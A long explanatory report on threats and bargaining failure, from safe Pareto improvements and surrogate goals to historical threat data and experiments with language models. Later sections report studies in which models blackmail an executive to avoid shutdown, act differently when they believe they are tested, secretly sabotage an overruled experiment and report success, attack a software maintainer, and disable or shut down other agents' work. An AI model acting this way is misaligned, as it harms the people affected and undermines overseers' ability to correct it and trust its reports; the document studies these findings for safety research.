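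### Making failure less destructive

Since bargaining may still fail, some researchers have looked for ways to make failure less harmful. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced one such method, the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off and can leave some better off, however they would otherwise have behaved. The lottery mentioned earlier, which replaces a war, is a simple example.

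The phrase "however they would otherwise have behaved" matters because people may disagree about what would happen without a deal. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares playing Chicken with giving both players $5. If each player expects to win at Chicken, both may prefer to play it rather than take the $5.

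*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs a replacement for Chicken that both players should prefer. The first number in each pair is the first driver's payoff.

| Outcome | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
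| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The drivers write their choices on paper after committing to act on the result. Every payoff in the replacement game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same, and a driver who would have dared on the road should also write "dare". If both write it, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash. This prevents 58% of the crashes without weakening either driver's bargaining position. They can't cancel all the crashes, because writing "dare" would then be safe and both would do it more often.

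This kind of improvement is possible in this game only because the second driver has a move that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never normally make that move, but the drivers can agree to use it in some cases and share the 8.

In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes, nobody crashes. The drivers always drive safely, but they sell an outsider the right to collect 24 from them whenever both write "dare". Writing "dare" is as risky as before, but the outsider now gains what the drivers lose. If the price matches the true odds, the drivers together do as well on average as they could. The outsider must be unable to influence the game, and the drivers must make no other commitments before the sale. The scheme also requires something that the parties can transfer without losing any of its value.

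To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs. Most methods could improve only 6–12% of the games. The best method, which lets the players pay each other, could improve 46%, but in most of those it could help only one player. These percentages may be a poor guide to real disputes, since a war that devastates both sides leaves much more room for improvement than a typical random game.

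The argument also assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), states this assumption formally. It would be violated by a person who acts bravely in a game on paper but timidly in a game with the same structure on the road.

### A floor under the losses

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) derive a more general limit on the damage. Each party submits a computer program that can read the other programs. If the programs' original plans would clash, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, and they choose one that appears on every list.

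In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they can't agree, both get nothing. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, so the first two slots are efficient, and each side gets at least 1 in both. By DiGiovanni and colleagues' result, each side can therefore count on at least 1, so the two could lose at most half of the available value rather than all of it.

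More generally, each party gets at least what it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. A party can safely agree to this because the minimum doesn't reward a stubborn opponent. If you fall back to the third slot, the other side gets 1, no more than it would have got by accepting your favourite slot.

When two groups divide a prize, the worst efficient outcome for each is usually that the other takes everything. Under the guarantee, bargaining then can't leave a group worse off than surrendering completely. The groups can still waste the whole prize, but neither can end up below zero. For example, if the badness weight is 100 and executed threats use a tenth of all resources, an otherwise perfect future is worth −9.1. If the victim's worst efficient outcome is a universe full of things it considers worthless, the guarantee raises the future's value to at least 0.

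The minimum can be much lower if one group sincerely wants something that another finds terrible. A deal with deep ecologists may guarantee animal welfarists only that the result is no worse than if the ecologists got every planet. The guarantee limits the harm that groups do to punish each other, but not the harm they would do anyway to get what they value.

The result also depends on strong conditions. The parties must know each other's payoffs and be able to read each other's programs accurately. They must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Each party must also accept more outcomes when doing so makes no difference to its expected payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that even under these conditions, the parties may get no more than the minimum if each is too optimistic about what the other will accept.

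Making failed negotiations less harmful could also encourage larger demands. In the simple commitment model above, where attempts to commit succeed half the time, punishments worth more than half the prize discourage each side from trying to commit when the other is trying. But if both sides expect to renegotiate the punishments away, and trying takes few resources, both will try, and a quarter of negotiations will end in deadlock. Making failure less harmful is therefore safe only if the parties keep making the demands they would have made otherwise.

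### Threatening a platinum sphere

A surrogate goal is one that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and changes their own values so that they also desperately want to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extorter might then threaten to make the sphere. If the victim refused and the extorter followed through, the result would be a harmless metal ball.

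A surrogate goal is meant to leave everything else about extortion unchanged, including how often the victim gives in. So it doesn't protect the resources that victims surrender, but it could greatly reduce the harm from executed threats. The table uses the earlier example of an otherwise perfect future in which executed threats use 1% of resources, with a badness weight of 100.

| Share of threats deflected to a harmless goal | Value of the future |
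|---|---|
| 0% | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.99 |

This assumes that surrogate goals don't make threats more common, but there is a wide margin for error. If surrogate goals deflected 90% of threats, executed threats would have to become about nine times as common for the future to be as bad as it would have been without those goals.

This works only if the threatener believes that the victim really cares about the sphere. Convincing the threatener could be difficult, because once the victim cares, they have good reason to hide it. An AI might be able to prove that it cares by letting others inspect a copy of itself, or its designers could include the surrogate goal from the start.

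The new threat should also be about as attractive to the threatener as the old one. If making spheres were much easier than carrying out death threats, there would be more extortion. If it were much harder, the threatener might stick with death threats, or punish the victim for adopting the goal. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

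The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original one. "Prevent murder" would be a poor choice for someone who fears death, because a single death threat would target both goals. Even with separate goals, an extorter who wanted more leverage might threaten both at once. Baumann suggests caring about the size of the sphere, so that an extorter can gain it by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead.

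Surrogate goals get more complicated when several people care about the same thing. Suppose a man's relatives also want him to live, but each has chosen a different surrogate goal. A threat to his life frightens the whole family, while a threat to make his sphere frightens only him, so an extorter might still prefer the death threat. The relatives could coordinate on related surrogate goals, but each might be tempted to choose one that attracts fewer threats.

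Even AIs clever enough to fight over galaxies might not adopt surrogate goals or safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AIs or the people supervising them might first make commitments that rule out these measures. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal.

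### Laws and alliances

Most parties should want some protection against extortion, because it destroys more than it transfers. In the earlier case where Bob refuses 60% of the time, Alice gains $100 on average and Bob loses $6,400. Someone equally likely to be in either position would lose $3,150 on average, and so should be willing to pay nearly that much for an effective ban. Even someone who always expected to be the extorter might agree to a ban for a little over $100, though paying people not to threaten others is uncomfortably close to extortion.

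A ban works by reducing what threateners can expect to gain. If a coalition fined Alice $5,000 whenever she pressed the button, she would need an 85% chance of being paid to break even, instead of 33%. If it fined her $5,000 for making the threat at all, she would lose money even if Bob was certain to pay. Baumann thinks criminal law works reasonably well against extortion today for this reason, and suggests that legal retaliation may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare.

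Victims who act together can also deter threats without a formal law. Suppose Alice's button took $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. She can extort them one at a time if they don't cooperate. But if they have agreed to retaliate together, she has less to gain from threatening any one of them than from threatening Bob, and she could lose just as much.

However, protection of this kind is a public good. Even parties that contribute nothing benefit when extortion becomes less profitable, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The parties most vulnerable to threats have the strongest reason to contribute, but they may not be the most powerful. Parties confident that they will only ever make threats have no reason to help unless someone compensates them.

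Groups with unusual values most need protection from threats. If only one small group cares about the suffering of simulated insects, others may not object when someone threatens to cause it. Baumann distinguishes between disapproving of a particular harm and disapproving of extortion in general. Only a general rule against extortion would protect the small group.

But a general rule has to define what counts as a threat. Forethought thinks an objective line may be very hard to draw, citing the failure of existing legal systems to exclude value-destroying threats. A court would have to judge whether the deep ecologists' plans were sincere, and what each group was entitled to before bargaining began. Groups that expected to make threats would push for a definition that permitted theirs.

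Even if the groups agreed on a definition, they might later disagree. Forethought argues that much of today's moral agreement comes from shared practical needs and pressure to conform. It expects views to diverge as people reflect for longer, redesign themselves and rely on differently trained AI advisers. Some members of the coalition could come to see a rule that everyone once considered fair as oppressive. They might then try to leave, and the coalition would have to carry out its own threats to stop them. A coalition strong enough to punish every extorter could also extort others.

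A court could enforce a ban on certain outcomes, such as creating minds that suffer intensely, without judging whether the plan behind them was sincere. Such a ban would cover the threats that most worry these researchers. Extorters could still threaten to withhold or destroy good things, but the potential loss from those threats is smaller. The main difficulty would be getting everyone to agree. The deep ecologists would probably object if the ban covered wild animals, and might demand something in return for accepting it.

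## How often are threats carried out among people, states and current AI systems?

History could help us make a realistic estimate, because laws, alliances and fear of retaliation already discourage threats today. But nobody has a complete record, for any kind of threat, of every threat made, whether the target gave in, and whether the threatener followed through. The fullest records concern governments, whose disputes usually leave some trace in newspapers and archives.

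### Military threats

Political scientists distinguish deterrent threats, which warn someone not to act, from compellent threats, which demand that they give something up or change what they are doing. Alice's threat is compellent. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 demands made on states under threat of military force. The targets complied in full with 87 of them, or 41%.

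The dataset records whether the threatener used force, but Sechser's article doesn't give the total. If states attacked only when a target failed to comply in full, they carried out at most 59% of the threats, and fewer if some were bluffing. But a state may also use a little force early on to show that it is serious, and some states want a war whatever the target's answer. Austria's leaders hoped that Serbia would reject their July 1914 ultimatum, because a refusal would give them a public reason to attack. A war like that looks like an executed threat even though the threat didn't cause it.

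States with more power to punish did not succeed more often when they made threats. Threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear states succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 46% for all other threats. States that outspent their targets on arms succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for those that didn't. Sechser suggests that giving in to a powerful state damages a target's reputation more than giving in to a weak one. Another possible explanation is that weak states make threats only when they expect to succeed.

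Sechser avoids disputes about the default by counting a threat as compellent if it aims to change who physically holds something, regardless of who has the better claim to it. This rule works fairly well for provinces and islands, but it can't be applied to galaxies yet because nobody holds them.

Wars are easier to count than threats. The Correlates of War project, the standard source, lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. They are concentrated among rivals. Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz found in 2000 that nearly six in ten long-running rivalries included at least one war, compared with about one in six of the briefest. But many wars begin without a demand, as when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 without an ultimatum. An earlier dataset understated how effective threats were because it treated every war as a failed threat.

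The rate also depends on the denominator. Sechser's cases average 2.5 threats a year. In a world of 100 countries, which form 4,950 pairs, that would be about one threat a year for every 2,000 pairs. Military threats between any two countries are therefore extremely rare, but most fall short of their aims.

### Sanctions

Sanctions are less drastic than war, and there are many more cases to study. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed sanctions. States imposed them in 845 cases (60%) and only threatened them in the other 567.

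Some of the 845 cases in which governments imposed sanctions began without any threat, so the 60% figure isn't the share of threats carried out. The dataset marks these cases, but the article doesn't report how many there are. In another 262 cases, the target conceded or the two sides settled before any sanctions began. In the remaining 305, the threat apparently achieved nothing and the government still didn't impose sanctions, although some of these cases may have ended in ways the researchers couldn't trace.

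| Share of imposed sanctions that followed a threat | Share of all threats carried out | Share carried out when the target held out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 43% | 58% |
| 25% | 27% | 41% |

The success rate of sanctions and threats of sanctions is just as uncertain. It is 27% if only concessions count as success and every unresolved case counts as a failure, but 56% if negotiated settlements also count as success and cases with unknown outcomes are left out.

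Some of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as a single threat. In the early 2000s the United States threatened sanctions against members of the new International Criminal Court unless they agreed to exempt Americans from prosecution. This one policy accounts for 71 cases. American law also threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism, and most countries never do. Morgan and colleagues count such a law as a threat only against countries that violate it, because including all the others would make threats look far more effective. This is sensible, but counting every country would have produced a much lower rate of executed threats.

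### Strikes and ransoms

When workers and their employer can't agree on a contract, the workers may strike, which harms both sides. Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy studied contract negotiations at large American employers from 1970 to 1989 and found that roughly one in ten led to a strike. In nearly half of the negotiations, the workers stayed on the job after the old contract expired while talks continued.

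Strikes take up very little working time, even when they are fairly common. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 16.7 million idle days in 2023 from strikes and lockouts involving at least 1,000 workers. That was unusually high, but only about 0.04% of the days Americans worked. Bargaining can therefore fail one time in ten while less than 0.1% of working time is lost, because most failures are short and neither side wants to ruin the other.

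Kidnapping for ransom is closer to Alice's button. The economist Anja Shortland reports that hostages survive well over nine in ten criminal kidnappings in which professional negotiators take part. Kidnappers who plan to kidnap again need families to believe that paying gets hostages released, and experienced advisers help families bargain without offering so much that they attract more kidnappers.

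Hostages fare much worse when the target of the threat refuses on principle to pay. In 2017 the think tank New America examined kidnappings of Westerners since 2001. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, where several governments have reportedly paid ransoms, but only 25% of their American hostages. Refusal to pay doesn't explain every death, since some hostages were killed in rescue attempts and some captors wanted publicity more than money.

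The refusals also don't seem to have protected other Americans. New America found no sign that kidnappers disproportionately took people from countries that pay ransoms. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a firm policy of refusal prevents threats, because a policy can't deter kidnappers who haven't heard of it or don't know that it applies. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigner they can reach and learn the person's nationality later.

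### The threats that nobody records

A threat that works immediately and in private may leave no trace. Families who pay a kidnapper quickly, for example, may never tell the police. More than 90% of Sechser's cases appear in news reports from the time, so private threats are probably underrepresented. The two datasets that scholars most often use to study conflict between states have a larger gap, because they leave out disputes that never led to military action or a higher risk of war. They can therefore miss threats that succeeded at once and threats that the target ignored.

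If, for each of Sechser's 210 threats, another had succeeded in secret, the success rate would rise from 41% to 71%, and the highest possible rate of execution would fall from 59% to 29%.

Recorded threats also tend to be cases where the outcome was in doubt. If a target is certain to give in, a hint may be enough, and if it is certain to refuse, there is little reason to threaten it. Deterrence is even harder to study, because when a state that received a warning doesn't attack, researchers have to judge whether it ever intended to. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticise two prominent studies for failing to deal with this problem. No government has carried out a nuclear threat since 1945, but even if the risk had been 1% a year, there would have been a 44% chance of that happening in none of those 81 years.

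Missing the threats that worked silently distorts the estimated rate at which threats are carried out, but it hardly changes the estimated total resources spent on carrying them out, because those threats used up almost nothing. Wars and long embargoes, which use up far more, are difficult to hide. The total is therefore easier to estimate than the rate, and it is closer to the threat share used in the earlier calculations. The amount that people surrender under silent threats remains unknown.

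### How much does violence cost?

The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank that publishes the Global Peace Index, estimated the economic impact of violence in 2024 at $19.97 trillion, or 11.6% of world output. The estimate covers armies, police, prisons, homicide, other violent crime, terrorism, refugees and output lost to war. It also includes a multiplier for the economic activity that the money might have produced elsewhere.

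About 73% of the total, or 8.5% of world output, is spending on the military and internal security. This is mostly what the earlier formula counts as the share of resources that goes to defence. The rest is about 3% of world output. Executed threats must be a fairly small part of that 3%, because most murders and assaults have nothing to do with a refused demand. But some military spending pays for wars that did follow a refusal.

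If future groups behaved like today's countries, they might spend several times as much on guarding against conflict as they lost in it. But a single year is a poor guide to the long-run average, because two of the 95 wars between states, the world wars, caused most of the deaths in battle. An estimate based on a typical decade would leave out most of the damage.

Output is also a poor measure of moral loss, because a bomb and a bridge may cost the same to build. Ordinary violence creates far less suffering for the resources used than carrying out a deliberate worst-case threat would, so its badness weight is lower.

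### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Experiments on AI systems avoid some of these problems, because researchers can record every move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models have since replaced all three. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

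In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation randomly replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18% of those that involved the actual use of nuclear weapons or something more extreme. The list of available actions included eight ways to make concessions, and no model ever chose one.

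On average, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Both sides moved at once, so the opponent had no chance to comply between the announcement and the action, and the figure doesn't measure how often the models followed through after an opponent refused to comply. Payne also reports that when Claude took one of the most extreme actions, it never did less than it had announced and did more 60% of the time. These figures appear to be sorted by what Claude did rather than what it said. If so, a threat of nuclear attack that ended in restraint would be counted among the mild actions, so the result doesn't show that Claude never bluffed about nuclear war.

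The setting made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and lost all of those games. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. In one game against itself, it played 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Deadlines came only with certain storylines, so other features of those storylines may explain part of the difference.

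All of this was role-play, and the models may have acted differently because no real people could die. The instructions also described one leader as tolerant of risk, and some told a player that its opportunity might not come again. The experiment is good evidence that these models could reason their way to carrying out terrible threats, but there is no reason to expect the 95% rate from Payne's scenarios in real disputes.

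### Blackmail and sabotage

Anthropic's blackmail tests from 2025 were also role-play. In the best-known one, a model managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

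These numbers measure how often the models made threats, not how often they would have carried them out, because the runs ended before the executive could refuse. If the executive had refused, a model that had sent the email might have exposed the affair, or it might not have, since exposure would no longer prevent the shutdown.

Newer models do much better on the same tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic has made substantial progress in reducing the behaviour. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports only 48 new runs, split between the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage. The models refused, or ran out of space partway through a refusal. But the scenarios had been public for a year, and developers may have trained their models on them. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public tests.

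Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure. In one simulation, an AI research assistant had objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent, and the project leader had already overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one run it replaced the key data with zeros and then reported that everything had gone well. Of the other eleven models, only one interfered secretly, in a single run, though most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly.

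The researchers searched for scenarios that would make models misbehave, and they warn against treating the rates as typical. In its reasoning, Gemini considered cancelling the job but expected that people would notice and restart it. A threat would not have helped, because threats work only if the other side hears them. A count of executed threats would miss this kind of conflict.

In at least one case outside the laboratory, a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent seems to have inflicted the harm first and used it as leverage afterwards, so the attack only loosely fits the definition of an executed threat.

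### Agents that get in each other's way

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with less role-play. Researchers told several agents to convert software to different programming languages, without telling them about one another, and watched for four hours. The agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and planted malicious code disguised as someone else's. Sometimes they explained their goals and coordinated instead.

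The agents had real control over a computer, but the researchers had given them incompatible tasks and unusually broad powers. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) notes that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment can therefore help explain how a conflict escalates once it has started, but not how often one would start.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured something closer to the share of value lost. They tested up to five recent models in 77 simulated scenarios where several people's requests compete for a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. Either one agent served everyone or each person had a separate agent. The table gives some results for Claude Opus 5. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients seen on time without another patient losing out, and the other figures are shares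 of the best possible result.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software release with limited testing time | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with information spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In the computing task, giving each person their own agent lost more than half of what a single agent achieved. The losses came from poor coordination rather than threats. In larger groups, many agents never did anything, and no one took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Clear instructions removed much of the problem. In the clinic, they raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95% across all scenarios, above the 84% that a single agent achieved without them. Failures like these should be easier to fix than failures between agents with incompatible goals.

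Hostile behaviour wasn't always wasteful either. The GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without permission, between about four and seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference was presumably bad for the people whose jobs were affected, but a count of hostile acts would have been a misleading measure of the overall loss.

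### A first test of surrogate goals

Researchers have also begun to test surrogate goals, one of the proposed remedies. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers aimed to make a model acting for the owner give in to both threats equally often, as a surrogate goal requires.

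Simply explaining the idea to the models worked poorly. Training them further on examples worked much better, as did a three-step method in which a model detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and then answered that version without seeing the original. The three-step method had fewer side effects than training. When money was at risk of burning for reasons unrelated to a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

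The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, which could only give in or refuse. Nobody played the extorter, so it didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to target it. It also can't be used to estimate how often AI systems give in. Some models tended to refuse every threat, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats about as readily as to serious ones. Oesterheld and colleagues rewrote the instructions to get more varied behaviour, so the rates at which models gave in partly reflect how the instructions were worded.

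### From today's disputes to disputes over space

Advanced agents may be better than governments at learning what the other side will do. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, which uses the sanctions data above, found that threats become more effective relative to imposed sanctions when there is less uncertainty. If this also holds for AIs that can inspect each other, they might carry out a smaller share of their threats. But, as Clifton warns, they might make more of them. The study measured uncertainty from countries' alliances, which is very different from reading an opponent's code.

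Stronger commitments could instead lead to more threats being carried out. In up to 305 of the sanctions cases, a government made a threat, got no concessions and didn't impose sanctions. If binding commitments had forced all of these governments to follow through, and nobody else had behaved differently, the share of cases that ended in sanctions would have risen from 60% to 81%. But targets would presumably have given in more often if they knew the threats were binding. The share would have stayed at 60% if about 27% of the targets that held out had conceded.

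There is some evidence that a show of force makes targets more likely to comply with a threat. In Sechser's data, targets complied in 50% of the cases where the threatener mobilised troops or made some other show of force, and in only 12.5% of the rest. But states may be more willing to mobilise when they already expect to succeed, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect.

The largest difference may be in the stakes. Suppose groups divide the reachable universe through 100 separate disputes, each over 1% of the resources. If each dispute has a 5% chance of ending in an executed threat that uses up a tenth of the resources in dispute, the expected threat share is 0.5%. After a few dozen disputes, the groups would have a fair idea of the risk and could try to reduce it.

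Now suppose the groups settle everything in a single negotiation with the same 5% chance of failure. The expected threat share is still 0.5%, but it will be 10% if the negotiation fails and zero if it succeeds. With a badness weight of 10, failure would make an otherwise perfect future worth −0.1, slightly worse than extinction. The groups would have no earlier failures of that size to learn from.

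Both examples assume that an executed threat uses up a tenth of what is in dispute. Alice spends $500 to press her button, which is 2.5% of everything she and Bob own. Governments usually choose sanctions that hurt their own countries very little, while countries in the world wars spent a large part of their output on fighting. The right figure for a dispute over galaxies could be inside or outside that range, and the expected loss is proportional to it.

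## How much could war between expanding civilizations physically destroy?

Open war could ruin galaxies, apart from any harm that groups do to one another as leverage. Destruction alone can't push the future's value below zero, but it could bring it closer to zero. How close depends on how civilisations scattered across space would behave and what physics allows them to do to one another.

### A war of all against all

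Torres, who writes on existential risk, argues in the Nautilus magazine article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Settlers on different planets would evolve apart, redesign their own bodies and minds, and develop different cultures, until some groups could hardly communicate or even tell whether the others were conscious. Without trust, each would arm itself and see its neighbours' defences as preparations for an attack.

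Thomas Hobbes's solution to this problem was a government strong enough to keep the peace, which he called the Leviathan. Torres thinks space is too big for such a government. The star Gliese 581, for example, is about 20 light-years away. If settlers there called Earth for help, a police force travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive about a century after the call. Deterrence may fail as well, because a victim with a huge number of neighbours might never learn which one had attacked. A civilisation might then strike first just because a neighbour could become dangerous later.

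*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) sets the argument out in steps and finds that its conclusion is only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, which doesn't make one likely. Isolation might even reduce conflict, since groups that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about.

The astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2018) replies in more detail in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. An attacker would have to send everything across interstellar distances, while the defenders would have better information and their forces close at hand. If the defenders were losing, they could wreck everything in the system except the star. An attacker who wanted matter could also find it elsewhere, since billions of stars would be undefended even if settlers held 99% of the galaxy's stars.

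Cirkovic also expects minds that no longer evolve by natural selection to lose the aggression that evolution gave us. This part of the reply is weaker because, as the bargaining models showed, secrets and an inability to make binding promises can lead to war between parties that feel no aggression.

In a *Futures* paper on the same subject, Torres imagines weapons that could destroy entire galaxies, which Cirkovic considers unreasonable speculation. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release. But an attacker could ruin a galaxy without scattering its stars by destroying the settlements around them and preventing anyone from rebuilding.

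Even the case for striking first may depend on how unseen third parties would respond. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines 16 earlier treatments of the question and finds that ten assume everyone knows who else is there. In Dam's example, a civilisation has found a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. With no one else involved, the civilisation can expect to be present for 2.63 of the next three periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might punish attackers or help those who show restraint. If the chance that such a party acts is at most 44.5%, striking is the better choice however it would respond. Over 200 later periods, this limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, striking could still be better, but the civilisation would need some idea of how unseen parties would respond.

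*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) starts from a fear much like Torres's but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a home planet unable to control its former colonies will eventually be too weak to fight them, so it survives by joining a network that defends its members collectively. This is possible, but it assumes that the network forms before a war starts.

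### It only takes one

Cirkovic's case is strongest against wars for plunder, and weaker against someone who destroys everything deliberately or by accident. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a spreading civilisation keeps adding independent actors, any of which might be able to start a catastrophe that spreads through the whole galaxy. Stone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering that is already happening on an astronomical scale. Destruction could be an improvement in such a universe, according to some moral views.

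The table gives Stone's guesses about whether each danger is possible, and whether it would end a galactic civilisation once it began.

| Danger | Basis | Possible | Fatal if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile self-replicating machines | Known physics | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligent AI | Known physics | 100% | 80% |
| Attack by aliens | Known physics, but no known aliens | 75% | 90% |
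| Societal collapse or loss of values | Not a question of physics | 10% | 100% |
| Vacuum decay | Extrapolated from known physics | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter | Speculative | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | Speculative | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to the constants of physics | Speculative | 10% | 100% |
| Contact with other universes | Speculative | 10% | 100% |
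| Time travel | Speculative | 10% | 50% |

Vacuum decay is the most serious danger that depends on new or uncertain physics. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, and something pushed a small region into a lower state, that region would grow at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. No one would see it coming, and there is no known defence.

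For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists about vacuum decay and received 20 replies. On average, respondents put the probability that vacuum decay is possible at 45.6%. The researchers also asked whether, if it is, an arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause it. Eleven respondents put the chance at 0%, and some of them argued that the extreme heat of the early universe would already have set it off. Five put the chance at 90% or more, arguing that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything physics permits.

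The published average for this second question is 18.8%, which appears too low, because the answers the paper describes imply an average of at least 25%. Those answers fall into two sharply different groups, so neither average represents them well. Multiplying the averages for the two questions gives a roughly 9–12% chance that someone could deliberately destroy the universe this way.

Stone's own estimate of 50% is much higher because he sides with the second camp. Lukas Finnveden objects in a comment on Stone's essay that physics can describe things nobody could ever make. For example, we can calculate how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

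If the rows of the table were independent, the chance that at least one danger is both possible and fatal would be above 99%. It falls to 71% if we exclude the machines, AI and aliens, which a prepared civilisation might fight off, and societal collapse, which needn't spread between stars. It falls to about 12–15% if we also use the survey for vacuum decay and 1% for the more speculative physics, which Stone calls the conservative choice. So his case depends mainly on whether defenders can stop machines and AIs, and on how much weight to give unconfirmed physics.

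### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that N independent actors each have a chance p of triggering such a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them does so for T years is

(1 − p)^(NT)

If p is one in a trillion, a single actor has a 99.9% chance of going a billion years without causing a catastrophe. With a billion actors, the chance of surviving even 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000.

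Spreading out also protects a civilisation, because one planet can rescue or resettle another. Toby Ord combines the two effects in a comment on Stone's essay. In his model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. A civilisation's chance of ending each century is about 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. The risk is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than safety, and with a million planets the risk is 63% per century.

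These results depend heavily on independence, which is doubtful for several reasons. One is that the laws of physics are the same for everyone. If there is an 85% chance that no unstoppable mechanism exists, there is at least an 85% chance that no such mechanism will ever destroy civilisation, however many actors there are. Putting an average p into the formula would instead predict almost certain ruin.

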